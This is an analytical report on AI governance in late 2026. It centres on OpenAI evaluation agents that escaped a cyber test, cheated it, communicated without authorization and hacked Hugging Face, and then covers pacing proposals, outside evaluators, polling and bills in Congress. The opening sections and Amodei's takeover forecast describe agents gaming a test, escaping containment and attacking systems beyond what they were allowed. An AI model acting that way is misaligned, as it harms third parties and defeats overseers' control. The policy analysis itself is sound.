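In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could carry out cyberattacks when hundreds of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had treated a powerful model as dangerous because foreigners might use it, but no foreigner or criminal took part in this attack.

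### A warning shot or a contained failure?

The damage was small. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material to a public page. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and spoke of an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In late August the evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many people had assumed that only one or two were responsible.

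One can reasonably argue that this was a contained failure. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that it did not plan to release. Once its engineers understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests and isolated the model. Nobody was hurt, and human hackers regularly do far more damage.

But OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams had noticed some of their unauthorized communication in late May, and the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how much it mattered. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until four days later. Jackson and Ford (2026) concluded in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that companies, governments and safety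 researchers were all unprepared even for the AI that already exists.

The limits of the investigation also alarmed them. OpenAI had asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the early signs in May and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

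OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It meets several of the conditions that opponents of AI development listed for a useful warning. It came suddenly, nobody could blame a human attacker, and the company responsible accepted that AI was the cause, unlike the hospitals in Holly Elmore's imagined disaster. However, no government had a suitable law ready to pass. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

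### Nine hours in September

Calls to slow down grew in early September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development.

Three of Amodei's main competitors agreed with him the same day. Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

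This looks a lot like Katja Grace's example of people who smell smoke at home. Because the statements were public, each executive knew the others had seen them. A few weeks earlier, any of them might have worried about being the only one to call for a slowdown.

Agreeing required little of them, though. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Berkowitz wondered whether the companies meant the same thing by "slow".

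### Amodei's two reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had convinced him, one of which was recursive self-improvement. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei thought people could easily dismiss the incident because the damage was minimal. He thought a more capable group with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe.

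He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period, counted from his essay, ends between March and September 2027.

His forecast depends on both reasons. The incident showed how the agents behaved but not how soon the forecast might come true, and faster progress would be less worrying if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. The evidence about behaviour is the stronger of the two. Nobody knows how much more capable the agents would have to be to keep control of millions of computers while engineers tried to remove them. Developers will also have tried to correct the behaviour in their next models.

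Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. He wanted every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

### Three steps

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

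Under the first, each company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly an employee's access, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

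Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's acknowledgment that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators inside a company could also tell its competitors whether it was really slowing down. Without them, companies would have little reason to believe each other's promises to do so.

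The second step was coordination among democracies. Leading companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help, because some of these agreements might be illegal.

The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News describes three levels of agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

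- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of new models before release, possibly run by a global standards body;
- a speed limit on AI systems that can develop better versions of themselves.

Amodei argued that each country would give up relatively little strategic advantage under a speed limit. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner had used the same history to argue against an AI treaty. Whether a speed limit would be as stable as the missile treaties depends on how much a country could gain by breaking it. Aschenbrenner's objection still applies if a few months of secret progress could bring a decisive lead, but it is much weaker if inspectors would notice a violation within weeks.

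### Two appeals from 2023

People had made similar appeals before. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and within months Musk had launched his own AI company.

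In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. The statement included no evidence, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it.

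The statement helped make extinction a respectable subject for politicians, though ChatGPT's popularity also contributed to their interest. That November, Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm, but the summit set no limits on AI.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
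|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | GPT-4's abilities and arguments about later systems | None given | The Hugging Face incident and faster progress since the summer |
| Request | A pause of at least six months | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Slower progress, checked by outsiders |
| Support | More than 30,000 people, but few heads of leading AI companies | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Musk, Altman and Hassabis on the same day |
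| Result | No pause at any leading laboratory | More political attention, but no limits | Outside evaluators and a delayed training run at Anthropic |

Amodei now says that a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

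This argument is good for laboratory research but less convincing for laws, inspections and treaties, which governments could have started preparing without an advanced model to study. The pause letter's signatories had wanted developers to work with policymakers on these measures. A defender of Amodei could answer that governments did not need a pause to write laws, and that a halt over GPT-4 would have looked like a false alarm within a year.

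His argument also means that a pause becomes most useful when it is most expensive. Models whose dangers are worth studying are also very valuable to customers and armies, so their developers have more to lose by waiting. A six-month pause in 2023 would have cost the companies far less.

### Why companies do not simply slow down

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, answered Amodei the same night. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without waiting for the government if they wanted to. If they didn't, he said, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit) or a trick to influence the elections.

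The usual objection to slowing down is competition. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them stopped for a year, its rivals would soon pass it, dangerous AI would arrive only slightly later, and the company would lose most of its influence over how others build AI. Katzke and Futerman describe the same trust dilemma between countries.

But Sacks's challenge is fair for measures that would set a company back less than a long pause. A company can admit outside evaluators or wait a few weeks before using a new model without falling far behind. Altman conceded this when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to follow Anthropic.

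### Suspicion of self-interest

The companies had their own reasons to call for moderate rules. Members of Congress were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Anthropic was also about to go public. Its initial public offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Less than two weeks later it announced the delay, and its share price rose 15.9 percent that day. Share prices rise for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the delay would harm the company much.

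A better test is whether Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic. In his second essay, quoted at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he opposes a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI more strictly. He also thinks that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. These positions leave Anthropic exposed to stricter rules and more lawsuits. But Anthropic, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, can afford mandatory tests more easily than a start-up can.

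A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, as American CFC makers' support for the Montreal Protocol showed.

Mowshowitz has a different objection, which does not assume bad faith. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic is making its rivals move faster while spreading safety standards that are still too low.

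### The antitrust suit

Sacks said the companies were free to slow down. Each can do so on its own, but they may not be free to agree to do it together. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026).

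Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because their customers would then get less for their money. If all four companies slowed down, people who pay monthly for the best available chatbot would wait longer for a better one. Four statements supporting a slowdown within nine hours gave the subscribers some evidence of an agreement. But American courts usually protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition, and the executives were partly doing that.

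The suit therefore threatens the second of Amodei's steps more than the first. One company can invite evaluators in by itself, but a private agreement on a common speed limit would look much more like what antitrust law forbids. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety. The US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026), in "AI & Antitrust", found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

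### How much time the American lead can buy

The most serious objection to pacing is that Chinese projects may not slow down. In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. President Trump pushed back against slowing down. Amodei accepts that a slowdown among democracies can last no longer than their lead. If it lasted longer, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead and create a significant national security risk.

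This limit is tight by his own figures. He estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he would like an extra year or two for safety research. If the lead is nine months and American companies use all of it, they would still be 3 to 15 months short of that.

The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow China down, and Amodei wants both. He supports three bills intended to restrain Chinese AI development, and would keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. The two policies may conflict, since Chinese officials could reasonably see the export controls as an attempt to win the race. But the controls may also give China a reason to negotiate, if it expects to fall further behind without a deal.

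Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei underestimates how much depends on China. Lifland points out that Amodei says little about international coordination in the second essay, yet promises that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, a modest agreement with China might supply the rest of that time. But if it would take many years, as Lifland believes, most of the danger would remain even if Amodei's domestic plan succeeded completely.

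### What had happened by December

The Hugging Face incident slowed OpenAI down for a time. The company isolated the model, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and tightened its safeguards. It also promised to pace its models' capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, but this leaves OpenAI to decide when that is necessary.

Anthropic has done the most to carry out the first step. In October it gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money.

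Three weeks after that announcement, METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers when those conclusions depended on evidence they could not see.

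Anthropic's reason makes sense for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company protecting its trade secrets would have removed the same material. The comparison with banks also fails here, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can demand documents and punish the bank, while METR relies on the company's permission and can't compel anyone.

Even so, METR's report strongly affected forecasts of when the danger would arrive, and outsiders could not have made its estimate from public information.

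On 30 November Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which described further voluntary measures and proposed a law. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, and had separately put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. Early news reports disagreed about what had been delayed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

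He also promised that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it for research that makes later models more capable. Under his proposed law, every leading company would have to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend the wait. The purpose is to stop each AI system from building the next one faster than people can examine them.

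Lifland estimated how much time each measure would gain, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Status | Median estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Under way at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | Promised by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
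| 60- to 90-day wait for all leading companies from January 2027 | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and the new model can benefit from it when training starts in January. A waiting period does more because it keeps the newest AI out of the research and applies again to each new generation. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the last one generously assumes that companies would wait after every small improvement.

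Amodei sees this as part of a pattern in which Anthropic has given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose much of its lead over competitors even if dangerous AI arrives only a few days later.

Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's plan to block models without suitable safeguards would require officials to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's own tests for biological weapons had shown how unclear such evidence can be. Officials could measure computing power more easily, although they would still have to decide how much to allow and how to tell research from other uses.

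The other two steps have made less progress. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but Congress has not required this by law. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but no agreement limits how fast either country may develop AI.

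## Public perceptions of timing in surveys, experiments and the 2026 US elections

Amodei's proposed law would need votes in Congress, whose members pay attention to what worries their voters. By autumn 2026, most Americans said in polls that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival, but very few ranked it among their most important issues.

Pollsters usually ask separately about when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it is and how much it matters politically, and a person's answer to one question doesn't determine the others. A voter can expect very capable AI soon and look forward to it, or fear it but care more about housing costs.

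### When people expect very capable AI

Americans have often expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. In an early pilot survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 44 percent by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Americans' median forecast put AGI two years away. In the same survey, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than people. The survey does not show that short timelines caused this support, because people who already fear AI may predict an earlier date as a result.

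Swedes gave much later dates. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), only 28.4 percent of respondents expected AGI, and they typically placed it more than 20 years away. More educated respondents did not give significantly different dates. Some of the gap between the two countries may come from how people understand the term "AGI". Someone who takes it to mean a chatbot that can talk sensibly about anything would think it is almost here, while someone who pictures a machine that could run a hospital would expect it much later.

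People can also expect capable AI soon without expecting much to change, which gives them little reason to treat a short timeline as an emergency. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compared the American public with economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers and highly accurate forecasters. The median member of each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but also expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year and the share of people in the labour force to shrink only about as much as demographic change would explain.

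### How dangerous they think it is

Estimates of public fear depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Almost four months earlier, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether humanity was *likely* to go extinct because of AI, and 27 percent said it was (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The events of the summer may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains most of it, because people can be very concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

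The polling firm YouGov has asked a similar question since 2023. That year, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

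In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in the United States, Germany and Italy. This may be changing in the United States. In a September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. If fear of AI becomes a mark of party loyalty, each party will find it easier to repeal limits the other has passed.

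Many people are also thinking of a different danger from the one that worries AI safety researchers. In a Quinnipiac University poll, even after the Hugging Face incident, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Fear of losing work to AI is more widespread than fear of extinction. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their own job to AI within two years.

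### Fear without priority

Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not list it in their top two.

Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone also seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to make it a top issue. Since 27 percent expected extinction and 25 percent expected it without making AI a top issue, about 2 percent both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. That is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 to 6 percent of everyone else, though rounding makes the comparison imprecise.

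Similarly, *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) found that Americans who feared nuclear war rarely named it as the country's most important problem, because it seemed far off and they felt helpless to prevent it.

Even vivid warnings may not make a danger seem closer. Late in 1983, scientists publicized the theory of nuclear winter and a huge American audience watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. In a master's thesis on the two campaigns, Powell concludes that nuclear war apparently seemed no more imminent afterwards.

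Distance in time cannot be the whole explanation. In a more recent YouGov poll, 46 percent of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, but American elections are not about nuclear war. Helplessness may matter more, since a voter who is angry about prices can vote against the party in power, but it is less obvious whom to vote for to prevent a nuclear war or an AI takeover.

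The usual survey question also makes long-term dangers look less important than people think they are. Pollsters traditionally ask for the most important problem facing "this country today", so someone worried about 2035 has good reason to name something else. In *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) instead asked about serious problems the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop them, and many more people named global warming or the environment. According to Stanford University's description of this research, 76 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such problems.

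Most people support action on AI even though the issue ranks low. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Politicians can therefore support limits on AI or ignore the subject without losing many votes.

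### Before and after the summer of 2026

Few polls have tracked opinion on AI comparably over a long period, according to Our World in Data, but two organizations asked the same questions before and after some of the events of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares about 1,300 adults surveyed in February and March with a similar number surveyed in June and July. Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions in September, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports the March result.

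| Question | Poll | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | Quinnipiac University | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI's effect on the United States over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41.9% (Feb.–March) | 39.5% (June–July) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65.4% (Feb.–March) | 67.9% (June–July) |
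| Oppose new data centres in their own area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 48.9% (Feb.–March) | 60.6% (June–July) |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, and opposition rose almost as much among them as it did overall, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the increase.

Between Annenberg's two surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos and bank regulators held emergency meetings about it. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market a few days before the second survey began. But the share of people who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent in the spring and 76 percent in the summer, so much of the public apparently did not notice events that had alarmed finance ministers. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show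 how people reacted to that.

Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after the attack and the calls to slow down, found no rise in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good. The question was about daily life, so the result is weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe. That share had risen by 11 points over the previous year, without any single event to explain it.

Slight differences in answer options can make opinion seem to change between polls when it hasn't. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) put the figure at 65 percent. But everyone in the first poll said "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", while about 12 percent in the second gave none of these answers. Among those in the second poll who gave one of the three answers, 74 percent said "too fast".

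### Telling people that AI is close

Many campaigners assume that people will support action if they believe a danger is near. They sometimes cite construal-level theory, a psychological theory developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people think abstractly about things that feel distant and concretely about things that feel close, as Max (2025) summarizes in *High vs. Low AGI*. The distance can be temporal, spatial, social (something that happens to strangers) or hypothetical (something that may never happen). For example, a couple may think about love and family a year before their wedding, but about shoes and parking the day before.

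Loss of control of AI is distant in several of these ways. It has not happened, it may never happen, and few people can picture it. According to the theory, most people will think about it in general terms, as "AI getting out of hand", rather than imagine what it would do to their own town.

Campaigners have tried to reduce this kind of distance for climate change by describing floods in people's own region instead of melting ice far away. In experiments, such messages can make climate change feel closer, but they do not reliably increase support for climate policy. The theory may be right about how people think and still be a poor guide to what they will support. When a flood feels close, the fuel tax meant to prevent it also feels close, and people think concretely about both.

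In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts of when AI will arrive affect people's views about it. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

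Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, found that reading an earlier date generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Nor did it increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a date were modestly more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

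According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), 2060, the most distant date, was the only one that significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than 2026. A forecaster who names a very early date may therefore persuade fewer people, even if the forecast is right.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If its four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of eight percentage points but could easily miss a difference of three. The experiment was also about jobs, and people might respond differently to a date for losing control of AI. Reading one paragraph in a survey is also very different from hearing the same forecast for months from scientists, politicians and friends. Still, this is the most direct evidence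 on the question, and it does not support the idea that announcing a closer date will by itself create demand for emergency measures.

### Extinction and everyday harms

Some critics of AI safety worry that warnings of extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

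Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded, in an account from the University of Zurich (2025), that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

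Warnings about extinction can raise concern, at least during a survey. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to produce a lasting public movement because people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to picture exponential growth, and do not see how the warnings relate to them. In the researchers' own tests, campaign messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern.

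Campaigners who want limits on the most powerful AI systems could use these nearer harms to get people's attention. The risk is that the resulting laws will address only those harms. A law that keeps children away from chatbots, or makes a data centre pay for its own electricity, may be good, but it would not stop a company from training an AI that the company cannot control.

### What moved voters in November

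Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that NBC's exit polls found voters cared most about the economy and strongly preferred the Democrats on it.

AI was a new issue in the 2026 campaign, mostly because of everyday harms. "The 2026 Midterms and AI", by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", in Transformer (November 2026), concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

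One reason may be that voters trusted neither party to deal with AI well, so the issue gave them little basis for choosing between the two. An AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that Americans had little confidence in either party on AI, although about eight in ten wanted people to keep control of the technology.

Data centres were different because voters could decide on them directly. Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, nearly all of which went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In exit polls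 reported in CBS News' "Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections" (2026), big majorities of voters also opposed building data centres in their own communities.

People can oppose a data centre at a planning hearing because of its location or electricity use, without forecasting what AI will do. If enough towns refuse data centres, companies may find it harder to expand the computing power they use for AI, which some people who fear extinction would welcome. But companies can also build elsewhere, and a local ban does not make the AI they train there any safer.

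Concern about catastrophe may have had more influence through campaign organizations than through ordinary voters. Transformer found that groups favouring AI safety did well in the elections, while those funded by the AI industry did poorly. These results could make members of Congress less afraid of the industry. But Democrats had a strong year, so the results may partly reflect which candidates each side chose to support.

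### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. According to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers.

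| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

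These proposals address the danger that voters ranked low, rather than utility bills or jobs. The elections are unlikely to have produced them. The Hugging Face incident and the companies' own calls for regulation are more likely causes, although the Democrats' victory improved the chances of passing something.

The MONITOR Act would replace the improvised approvals of June and July with a legal requirement. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards pacing, and its evaluators would work for the government, which would give them a power that METR lacks at Anthropic. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on the first day of the new session in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then. A legislator who accepted that forecast would want at least the evaluators to start at once, while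 one who expected AGI in 2040 could reasonably prefer to spend the 18 months getting the rules right.

Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature, and he had delayed a much milder order because he feared it would endanger the American lead in AI. Voters seem less attached to that lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

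Voters were much more divided over working with other countries. When Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation internationally and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. A Republican president could therefore slow AI down at home with most voters' support, but he would risk angering his own party if he negotiated the same limits with China.

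## The United Nations and the Trump–Xi talks, September to November 2026

President Trump had an opportunity to negotiate limits on AI development with China when President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. World leaders were meeting at the United Nations in New York at the time, and less than two weeks earlier the heads of four leading AI companies had called for slower development. Trump and Xi agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to limit its development.

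### Three days at the United Nations

On 21 September the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face incident. On the same day, Finland and Norway led 22 countries, about one in nine UN members, in declaring that people must keep control of AI.

The next day António Guterres used his farewell address as Secretary-General to call for "responsible pacing" of AI, ten days after Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing. The presidents of France and Finland also pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response to the week's events by the head of the Future of Life Institute.

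On 23 September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, where the United States and China have permanent seats. The company whose agents had escaped and the company they had attacked both asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would not directly limit how fast AI develops.

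The week's warnings, as Aguirre reports them, included no dates. Amodei had written in his essay that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. But a minister who heard only the speeches in New York could have agreed with all of them and still assumed there was time for ordinary diplomacy.

Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted much more, including licences for developers, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wanted every country to shut out AI companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. The 22 countries could try this without American or Chinese permission. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. However, a small country that shut out the leading AI companies might hurt its own people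 more than the companies.

### What the two governments agreed in Washington

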